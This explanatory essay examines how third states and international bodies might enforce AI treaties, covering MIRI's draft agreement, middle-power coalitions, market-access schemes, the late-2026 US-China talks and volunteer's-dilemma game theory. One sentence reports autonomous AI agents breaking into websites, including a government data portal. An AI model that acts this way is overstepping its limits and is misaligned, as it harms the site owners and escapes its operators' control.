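# Enforcement of AI agreements by states and bodies outside the dispute

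## What it means for outsiders to enforce an AI agreement

An international agreement on artificial intelligence is a set of promises between states about how they, and the companies under their control, will develop or use the technology. The most demanding proposals would limit the training of the most powerful models to delay superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to build it safely. Enforcement is whatever makes a state worse off for breaking its promise. The states that exchanged the promises can do some of this themselves, mainly by threatening to resume what they gave up. Enforcement is called outside enforcement when a state that the breach did not directly injure, or an international organization, takes part.

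Suppose states A and B have agreed not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of computation. A publicly accuses B of exceeding the limit at a data center. B replies that the chips there were only serving an existing model to customers. A has satellite images of the cooling plant and an intercepted message from an engineer, but it will release only the images because publishing the message would reveal how A obtained it. State C has no quarrel with either state and sells equipment to both. Its government must decide by the end of the month whether to let the next shipment to B leave port.

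A is B's rival and would benefit from a cancelled shipment whether or not its accusation was true, so C should give the accusation only limited weight. As an illustration, C's officials might initially put the chance of B cheating at 10%, and expect A to accuse B in 90% of the cases where B cheats and 20% of the cases where it does not. After an accusation, they should raise their estimate to one in three, so if C punished B on A's word alone, it would more likely than not be punishing an innocent state. C might also have its own instruments, which detect a forbidden run 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time, with errors independent of A's. If those instruments also indicate a violation, the estimate rises to about 89%.

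### The four tasks

A's accusation leads to enforcement only if someone detects the suspected breach, attributes it to a party, judges whether it broke the agreement, and imposes a penalty.

Detection means noticing an event that the agreement may forbid, such as a building drawing far more power than its declared use would need. Attribution means establishing who ran the computation and whether the government ordered it, tolerated it or knew nothing about it. AI makes attribution harder than usual because private companies do most of the work and their software sometimes acts without instruction. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warns that if a similar incident entangled the United States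 and China, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Once the act has been traced to its source, someone has to judge whether it breaks the agreement. The rule may be unclear even when the facts are plain. B might admit the run but argue that it stayed under the limit, because part of the computation only refined an older model. Finally, someone has to impose a penalty, which can range from public blame to a halt in chip sales to the use of force.

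An outsider can carry out some parts of enforcement without the rest. A state with good satellites can publish what it sees and leave the consequences to others. A tribunal without its own intelligence service can judge on evidence that the disputing states submit. Outsiders are least often able to handle attribution alone, because the evidence needed (logs, staff, the chips themselves) is usually inside the accused state, which has to grant access.

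Imposing a penalty is the easiest part of enforcement to separate from the rest, since C can stop a shipment to B on A's word alone. But if C would have stopped it whether or not B had cheated, the penalty gives B no reason to keep the agreement. A penalty enforces the agreement only to the extent that it depends on whether B cheated. So C can leave the fact-finding to others, but it needs someone to do it honestly and a way to tell that they have.

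Existing institutions tend to handle only part of enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and its board can find that a state has breached its safeguards obligations. The agency itself can impose little more than the withdrawal of technical help and the suspension of membership rights. For heavier penalties, the board reports the breach to the UN Security Council, where governments with their own interests decide how to respond.

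### Who the outsiders are

A and B are the disputants. Anyone the breach did not directly injure is a bystander, but bystanders have very different reasons to help.

A non-party state has not joined the agreement, so it has no obligations under it. It may even profit from a breach by selling the violator what the members withhold. It can still have a lot of influence if it controls something the disputants need. A member state that the breach did not directly injure has at least accepted the rules, and the agreement may oblige it to act. If limits on AI make it safer, every violation also reduces its safety, but it shares that loss with all the other members and can hope that one of them will act first.

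A guarantor has promised in advance to act against whoever breaks the agreement, as five European powers did for Belgium's neutrality in 1839. The promise gives it a reason to act that other outsiders lack, because its other promises become less credible if it does nothing.

States may appoint an international body as arbiter, the single authority that judges violations and in some designs punishes them, because it has permanent staff, a settled procedure and some claim to neutrality. It has no market to close or chips to withhold, and it has only the powers its members allow. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China, the most likely parties to a dispute, can each veto any sanctions against them.

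Whether anyone is a bystander to a forbidden training run depends on what one believes about the danger. If a superintelligence built in B could kill people everywhere, then B has wronged C as much as it has wronged A. If it would mainly shift the balance of power between A and B, C is closer to a spectator or a supplier. A government that cannot decide between these views has some reason to wait, but a training run may be over in months.

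### Holding members to their word, and getting others to join

Proposals for AI agreements often ask outsiders both to hold the disputing states to promises they made and to press non-members to join, or at least not to undermine the states that did. A single measure can do both. If the suppliers of advanced chips sell only to members in good standing, they punish members that cheat and put pressure on states that stay out.

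Restraining a violator is different from getting a non-member to join, and evidence about one transfers poorly to the other. Outsiders can point out that a violator signed the agreement, but a non-member can fairly answer that it has broken nothing. Violators also hide what they do, so outsiders must detect a violation and identify who committed it before they can act, whereas anyone can look up who has not joined. A treaty that gained members by shutting non-members out of trade is evidence that exclusion can recruit, but not that members could catch a violator or would be willing to punish one.

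Pressure by one rival on another is a third case. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent computing power, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* adds that the administration moved to examine processor exports to several other countries more closely. Such rules draw in third states, but China never agreed to them. A third state that helps apply them is therefore carrying out American policy, which is weak evidence that it would punish breaches of a treaty even-handedly.

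### What existed in late 2026

The United States and China came closest to an agreement during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments announced two smaller steps instead. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents, with the next exchange to occur by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not the technical term defined above.) The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has the same two items but refers to "AI" instead.

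Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who set up the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of mid-November left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. It was also not known whether the text defines an "incident", a gap the investor Stephen Wu raised with the news agency AFP: a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash might count.

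Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent said on television that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account contains no such commitment. None of these reports mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place or the leaders' conversation replaced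 it.

Even if it worked well, the channel would give outsiders no role. The governments have described it as bilateral, and they have announced no third party to check messages and no consequence for a false one. It could help the disputants with attribution, since B could tell A within hours that an intrusion was an accident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom The Straits Times also quotes, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

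Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They want companies to submit to independent evaluation and to mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

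Of the four tasks, the proposed institution would help with detection and perhaps attribution, and it would give governments a forum for judging. The appeal does not mention penalties. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and the comparison fits that division of labor. The appeal itself founds no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. The same article lists the United States, China, Britain and France as absent at launch, though France reportedly joined later. Among the places most important to making advanced chips, the Netherlands signed, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were not on the launch list.

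The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess existing research. It released its first thematic brief on the day of the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others talk. The Assembly confined both to non-military matters and asked the panel for findings that do not prescribe policy. The panel may in time give governments a shared understanding of what AI systems can do, which would make any later judgment easier, but it has no right to inspect anything or to rule on whether a state has kept its word.

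The US government has resisted even the idea of a stronger international body. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump's talk of guardrails fourteen months later was a change of tone, and KJZZ treated it that way, but he was describing a deal between two governments.

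In November, France gathered further pledges in the Paris Call for AI Safety. Governments and companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The French group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

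One AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, is designed to be binding. It opened for signature in September 2024, but it would be of little use to state C. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defense, so a government could exempt the training run in A's complaint. Compliance is monitored through periodic reports to a conference of the parties. States that disagree about the convention's meaning are to negotiate or find other peaceful means of settling the dispute, and the conference can help, but nobody can impose a penalty. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, but that is the internal law of a union with its own court, and the fines fall on companies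 rather than states.

No existing international AI agreement, then, gives an outside state or body the task of punishing a state that breaks it. Nobody has yet seen a bystander enforce such an agreement or decline to, so the evidence on how bystanders would behave has to come largely from other fields: game theory and laboratory experiments, old guarantees and collective security, treaties on trade and weapons, and statistics on sanctions and alliances. Much of that evidence concerns the last of the four tasks. When an army crossed a guaranteed frontier, the guarantors knew who had sent it and had to decide whether to fight. C may face a similar decision, but it first has to find out what happened in the data center.

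## What draft AI treaties ask of outsiders

Several groups have drafted proposals for how governments might enforce an AI treaty. The drafts are useful because they spell out who would have to detect a forbidden training run, judge it, and bear the burden of punishing it, and what would happen if the violator were the United States or China. They are not evidence that states would behave as proposed.

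The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence made with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other states would join. The plan needs those other states because, Scher and colleagues estimate, a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would last only until the next closest actor caught up, probably in a couple of years. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

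The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic a computer performs). Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so they would need about two years for 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, even with the chips running at half their rated speed.

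### An agreement run by the two superpowers

The United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council. The Council sets policy, pays the budget and appoints the head of a technical body that tracks chips and coordinates inspections. It can act only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's actions. The Council may admit more members or invite other governments into its debates. It can also amend the treaty alone, while other parties can only recommend amendments. If state C joined, it would take on the duties of membership without a vote on the Council.

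National intelligence services would do much of the detecting. Parties may monitor one another with satellites, intercepted signals and other remote means, and promise not to interfere with this monitoring. They also promise asylum to people who report hidden data centers or secret training runs. The technical body passes everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, each of which runs its own verification program. Other parties have no equivalent right, so C might have to judge an accusation with less evidence than either the accuser or the accused has.

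Any party can ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call. But the Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and the articles do not exclude an accused member from the decision. China could therefore block an inspection of a Chinese data center, and the United States could block one in Texas. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the drafters took the idea of short-notice inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

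The consensus rule also seems to cover findings of violation. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action, but it cannot order C to impose sanctions. A recommendation might be enough against a smaller party if the United States and China agree. If either of those two is accused, the Council would need its agreement to find a violation.

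An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which is quick by diplomatic standards. Scher and colleagues hope that this is fast enough for accusers to wait for a ruling before they act. However, the hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would have passed the limit before its owner had to explain anything. That would not in itself be a catastrophe, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, but outsiders who wait for a ruling will often be responding to a finished run.

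Each superpower's power to refuse approval might be what restrains the other. Chips cannot move, even within a country, without the technical body's approval, which either Council member can veto. MIRI's *Summary* of the articles extends this rule to chip-making equipment. Every training run above 10²² FLOP also needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If the United States believed that China was cheating, it could immediately halt declared Chinese training runs and chip deliveries without proving anything, and China could do the same in return. The threat of retaliation gives the accuser some reason not to invent violations.

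Under these rules, C no longer decides whether its shipment to B leaves port. If A is on the Council, A's veto stops the shipment, and C must comply and lose the sale. C could not insist on better evidence first. The draft solves the problem of a bystander's hesitation by taking away its choice, which works only if C is willing to join on those terms and keeps obeying when it doubts A's claims.

### Standing aside while others act

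Each party promises to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" that other parties take against the development of superintelligence by states outside the treaty. A government can meet this duty by doing nothing, so the promise is much easier to keep than a guarantor's promise to fight. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the drafters used as their model, requires less, because its members promise only not to help others obtain nuclear weapons.

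Suppliers have a more active duty. The parties must deny non-parties the chips and manufacturing capacity that could lead to superintelligence, so a chip exporter gives up customers until they join. Someone also has to monitor the non-parties. In a post on states that refuse to join, MIRI acknowledges that this is expensive and that small countries are the most likely to hesitate, since the costs are large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity. MIRI expects the founding powers to carry most of the early burden. New members would receive technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters, and states that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services.

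Article XII of the draft sets out escalating measures for harder cases. Before acting, a party needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. Except in emergencies, governments first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, any party may take what the draft calls protective actions, including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a regime.

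Article II automatically treats unauthorized development that exceeds the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The accuser therefore has to prove only that the run took place and was too large, not what the developers intended. This narrows the dispute a good deal but leaves the harder factual question, which in the case of A and B was whether the chips were training a model or serving one.

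A state decides for itself whether it has credible evidence, and the Council reviews the state's protective action only afterwards. If the Council finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can respond as it would to any other violation. But a country that had bombed another country's data center could block that finding if it sat on the Council. The other parties promise not to treat "measured" protective actions as provocations and not to retaliate. They would still have to decide whether the strike had been measured, under pressure from rival superpowers.

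No third state could plausibly strike a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia, so only one superpower could take the most forceful measures against the other. Under the draft, everyone else is asked not to punish whichever superpower acts. Scher and colleagues argue that writing such rules down is better than leaving them implicit, because clear threats deter better and explicit conditions make abuse harder. The argument about deterrence is stronger than the one about abuse, given who conducts the review.

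A state that wishes to leave must give 12 months' notice and, within that period, remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. It remains subject to protective actions after it leaves. These terms require far more of departing members than other treaties do, and one of the drafters has publicly expressed little confidence in them. A superpower that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention three stronger options that they left out of the text: switches that let the United States and China shut off each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several parties renew their licenses, and placing important data centers in third countries, where the host could seize them if their owner withdrew. The last option would give outsiders something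 like the role of an escrow agent, because the host would already have the data centers on its territory, but it would still have to be willing to seize them from a superpower.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that pursue forbidden technology. They are awkward examples, partly because North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues themselves point out. Partial failure is also more tolerable with nuclear weapons, since the world can survive a few more states having them, while the drafters think even one superintelligence would be too many.

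MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler. The essay argues that some governments and companies will want superintelligence too much to be deterred, so a coalition has to defeat their projects physically. It also argues that states that see the danger will pay for this as they have paid for wars. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output.

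The comparison leaves out bystanders, because every member of such an alliance believes that the enemy threatens it directly. All seven of the essay's cases are alliances that did form, so we cannot learn from them how often a common threat failed to unite rivals. The enemy in each case was also outside the alliance, but here it might be one of the two members that run it. The essay concedes that the threat from AI may not look clear, external or defeatable, and predicts that it will become clearer in time.

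### Starting without the superpowers

Under a second proposal, middle powers (states other than the United States and China with enough economic or technical weight to matter in AI) would form a coalition without waiting for the two superpowers, then press them to join. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay critical of the proposal, attributes it to the safety organizations Conjecture and ControlAI. Its proponents treat it as a complement to inspection rules like MIRI's, addressing how states that want such rules can make the others accept them.

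The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Before that, a government could sign to show its willingness without having to punish anyone. The figures are meant to be high enough that the coalition could put real pressure on a superpower, but low enough that it could reach them without a superpower among its members.

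The two conditions select for different countries. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce roughly 30% of world output at market exchange rates, but have only about 9% of the world's people. To meet the population condition, they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Neither condition measures control over AI. The European Union and India could satisfy both without Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, which are home to most of the firms that make advanced chips and their memory.

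The proposal sets a penalty in advance for each red line, a stage of AI research that it treats as dangerous. Members would begin with export controls on AI hardware and software and import restrictions on AI services from non-members. As an outside project got closer to superintelligence, members would move to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, the coalition would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

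All members would escalate at the same moment. This makes the penalties predictable for the target and is also meant to spread the retaliation across the coalition. Spreading the retaliation is harder, because the superpower decides where it falls. Suppose ten members each value stopping a violation at 10 and lose 2 by imposing sanctions, and the superpower can do 30 of damage in return. If the damage is spread evenly, each member loses 5 in total, so all of them have reason to go along. If the superpower concentrates the damage on one member, that member loses 32. The other nine could each pay about 2.4 to cover its net loss of 22 and still come out well ahead, but they would have to arrange those payments separately from the joint escalation.

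One critic of the proposal made this objection by pointing to American practice. Washington has many ways to press governments one at a time and can make it attractive for one of them to defect early. China has its own methods. A co-author called this a good point and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. The co-author suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, and added that the plan ultimately depends on governments accepting the danger of superintelligence, including the danger that one superpower permanently dominates everyone else. A government that accepts this is hard to bribe, because it expects to lose its independence even in the best case.

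Heavy penalties for defectors mostly shift the problem to whoever would have to impose them while a superpower was rewarding the defector. The appeal to conviction is more convincing, but it makes the coalition only as strong as the belief of its least worried member. Leicht calls the plan an all-in strategy with no off-ramps and large rewards for defection. He thinks governments already short of money and strategic room would refuse to use their leverage for a global mission. In his view, states with important positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but using it would be economically suicidal.

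Recent events show that the United States can cut others off from American AI models. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, Brookings reports. But the directive did not single out any government, and nobody was trying to break up a coalition, so it is only weak evidence of how Washington would use this power to punish a group of allies.

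The coalition would also have trouble verifying the conduct it was punishing. Inspectors can enter a superpower's data centers only after it accepts the inspection rules, which is what the pressure is meant to achieve. Until then, members depend on remote observation, leaks and what the rival superpower tells them. Fixed penalties reduce haggling over how to respond, but members must still decide whether anyone has crossed a red line, and one that fears retaliation can always call the evidence insufficient.

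The authors also recognize a problem of timing. The same critic argued that leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic losses for a chance to get it. One author replied that this is why the plan includes a claim to self-defense, and that harsh economic measures might slow the superpowers long enough for middle powers to prepare military deterrence. An earlier paper by the same group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, warns that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies. On this account, penalties work best early, when the danger is least visible and the public is least willing to pay for them.

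The coalition is meant to get the superpowers to change course as it grows. The disadvantages of staying out increase with each new member, and each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first, which gives both a real incentive to join. But if the United States joined to isolate China, or China joined to isolate the United States, the excluded side would see the coalition as a rival bloc and give its findings about as much weight as C gives A's accusations.

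### Certificates and market access

Less ambitious designs rely on trade alone. In 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an international organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Each state would regulate its own AI companies, and the organization would audit whether the state's rules and their enforcement met a common standard, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national oversight of air safety. Member states would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could also withhold specialized hardware from those jurisdictions.

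National regulators do most of the detection, since they have legal access to companies and outsiders do not. The organization judges compliance, and importers and exporters in the member states bear the financial cost of enforcement. Because the certificate attaches to the state, C would only need to know whether B's certificate was still valid, and would not have to trace a particular training run to a particular laboratory. Enforcement would cost little against a small country that wants to sell abroad. Against the United States, it would mean giving up American software on which the enforcers' economies depend, so an auditor would be under great pressure to renew the certificate. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its most dangerous training run in a military program.

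Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose pressuring companies directly. In a commentary that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes, they suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, the EU's member states and others make access to their combined markets conditional on safety rules. Companies would have to test models before release and submit to independent audits. The governments would share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and would work toward agreed red lines at a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

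When market access depends on an examination, a company that wants customers has to show the examiners that its model is safe, so outsiders don't have to break into a secret program to find out. But this covers only models that are for sale. A laboratory that kept its strongest system for internal research, or a government that never meant to sell one, would lose nothing by being shut out of the market. Market access can therefore support rules about products far better than it can support a ban on training.

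Leicht doubts that it would hold even for products. The European Union's AI Act already sets conditions for entering a large market, and he expects any developer who finds a requirement too burdensome to enlist the US government against it. In his view, such rules succeed when officials settle them quietly and companies adapt before politicians notice, and AI is now too prominent for that. His argument is a forecast about political will. Several large markets acting together would be harder to threaten than the European Union alone, but a superpower would also have more members to pressure individually.

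An agency that verified compliance but imposed no penalties would require the least from outsiders. The Call for Control proposes roughly this kind of agency. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals with about $10 million to distribute, lists middle powers as possible neutral parties for verifying agreements. Researchers could work out the details of that role, but the United States and China would have to accept it.

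An agency that can verify violations but not punish them can still be very useful when the injured party can punish. If A is a superpower and the agency confirms its accusation against B, A can respond itself by resuming training. If the accusation is false, the agency protects B. When both superpowers cheat, or both would rather not know, the agency can only publish its findings.

### Doing without outside punishment

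The superpowers may need little policing. Governments want superintelligence because it might give one state a decisive military advantage. If it would, a state that is falling behind has reason to attack before the leader finishes, and the leader is more likely to lose control of what it builds because it is hurrying. Even a successful project could leave unaccountable power in a few hands. The prospect of a decisive advantage therefore also makes the race dangerous, and a government that understood this would want to stop as long as its rival stopped too.

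Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. Outsiders could then sustain restraint just by providing reliable information. If racing alone is worth 6 instead of 3, racing is better at every value of *p*, and when each side is sure that the other will hold back, only a penalty worth more than 2 will keep it from racing.

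The argument is logically sound, but it only persuades people who accept its premises. Scher and colleagues largely accept them and describe the incentives to cheat as illusory. They still include military action because some leaders may believe the incentives are real. A government that is confident it can control its superintelligence, and finish building it before anyone can attack, is playing the second version of the game.

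Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the rivals to enforce restraint on each other. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their argument that a great power will fear for its survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and so will stop the project by force. It would start with cyberattacks on data centers and, if necessary, go on to strike computing and energy infrastructure. Each side knows this in advance, which should discourage both from racing. Because the enforcer is also the potential victim, the scheme doesn't require persuading outsiders to get involved.

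The methods are the same as those in MIRI's Article XII, without the public statement, the required earlier steps or the review. The risk of error is also the same, but the consequences are worse because a government that misreads a busy data center may start a war with a nuclear power. Third states have no assigned role, but many would be involved because they host data centers run by superpowers' companies, and those data centers would be targets.

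Legal researchers have also proposed treaty-following AI agents, which would carry out their government's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a specified treaty. Enforcement would be automatic, so no one would have to decide whether to punish a violation. Other states would still need to confirm that the systems in use were the ones they had examined and that nobody had retrained them. The method suits treaties about what AI agents do, such as limits on cyberattacks. It is less useful for a ban on training, because a government can break that ban by training a new model without the constraint.

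Forethought, a research organization, has published very different advice for middle powers. Its author expects American companies to build superintelligence, leaving the United States with perhaps 99% of world output. The advice is for middle powers to bargain now, while Washington needs their help to beat China. They would supply chips and other help in exchange for access to the best models, with kill switches to enforce the bargain. They would also press for American military AI that obeys international law, which is close to making treaty-following AI a condition of alliance.

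An advantage of the plan is that it gives each middle power something for itself, which the coalition proposal mostly asks them to forgo. But it depends on the United States keeping its side of the deal. In *The Moonshot*, written after the June directive, Leicht (2026) argues that neither interdependence nor rational economic incentives truly bind the current administration, so no ally can rely on American frontier AI. He still thinks negotiated access is the best outcome to aim for, but doubts it will be available in every scenario. Kill switches would address this worry if they work and the supplier dares to use them.

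Outsiders that strike such bargains are no longer neutral in a treaty between the United States and China. A country that has promised its chips to the United States in return for access to American models cannot easily withhold them when the United States exceeds a training limit, because it would be giving up that access. China would also have little reason to trust that country's judgment about a Chinese data center.

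## Why many possible enforcers may do less than one

Every proposal that relies on outsiders needs at least one of them to punish a violator despite the harm to itself. Suppose everyone knows that B exceeded the training limit, and C is one of several states that could respond. They all want B punished, but each would rather another state did it, because the punisher loses sales and may face retaliation, while the benefit goes to everyone. Economists call it free riding when someone enjoys a shared benefit and leaves others to provide it. B free rides on the agreement by cheating, and if C leaves the punishing to others, it free rides on enforcement, which is known as second-order free riding.

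The simplest models of this problem assume that all the states have the same stake, that they choose whether to enforce at the same moment without consulting each other, and that nothing they do affects later disputes.

### When one punisher is enough

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) describes a game in which one volunteer can produce a benefit for a whole group. When the game is applied to punishment, each of *n* bystander states gains *b* if at least one of them punishes B, and each one that punishes loses *c*, which is less than *b*. A lone bystander always punishes, since it ends up with *b* − *c* instead of nothing. With several bystanders, the game is in equilibrium (no state gains by changing only its own choice) when exactly one punishes. But there are *n* such equilibria, one for each possible punisher, and states that cannot talk have no way to choose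 among them.

Identical states that cannot coordinate may instead all behave alike, each punishing with some probability. Let *q* be the probability that a state abstains. C gets *b* − *c* if it punishes. If it abstains, it gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 states all abstain too, so it expects *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)). C will leave its choice to chance only if the two amounts are equal, which requires

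*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

The probability that nobody punishes is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). The table gives some values.

| Bystanders | Each one acts, if *c* is a quarter of *b* | Nobody acts, if *c* is a quarter of *b* | Nobody acts, if *c* is three quarters of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 56% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 70% |
| 20 | 7% | 23% | 74% |

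As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards *c*/*b* but never reaches it. Many bystanders are therefore nearly as reliable as one when *c*, the burden of punishing, is small compared with *b*, what each state gains from the punishment. When *c* is three quarters of *b*, a lone bystander would still act every time, but a group of twenty would do nothing in about three cases out of four. If B would lose twice as much from the penalty as it gains by cheating, it must expect punishment more than half the time to be deterred. Twenty bystanders would then deter B when *c* is small, but not when it is three quarters of *b*.

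Doubt about the facts has the same effect as a higher cost. After A's accusation alone, C thought there was a one in three chance that B had cheated. If each state values punishing a guilty B at 4*c* and gains nothing from punishing an innocent one, its expected benefit is only 4*c*/3, and the right-hand column of the table applies. There is then a 70% chance that none of five bystanders acts. If evidence raised every bystander's estimate to 89%, that chance would fall to about 20%. An agency that can verify cheating but not punish it could therefore make punishment by the same group of states much more likely.

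The prediction that each state does less in a larger group is better supported than the prediction that the group as a whole does less. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes this as the usual experimental result. Goeree and colleagues can explain it by assuming that people's choices are partly random, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who volunteers even when self-interest favors leaving it to others.

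Some people also prefer to be the one who helps, even if someone else would otherwise do it. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) estimated that they made up between 15% and 36% of participants in an experiment on giving up money for an unlucky group member. The share was lowest when helping was expensive and anonymous. A government that wants to be seen as a leader may behave similarly, but punishing a superpower would cost it far more than the one to four dollars at stake in the experiment.

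### Unequal stakes, talk and shared costs

States differ in how much they would lose by punishing a violation. Diekmann's *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (1993) considers a price cartel in which one firm undercuts the others and any of them can punish it. If each firm chooses at random whether to punish, the firm with the lowest cost of punishing is the least likely to do it. This is because a firm will choose at random only if it is indifferent between punishing and leaving it to the others. The firm with the lowest cost is indifferent only if the others are very likely to punish, while the others are indifferent only if that firm probably won't.

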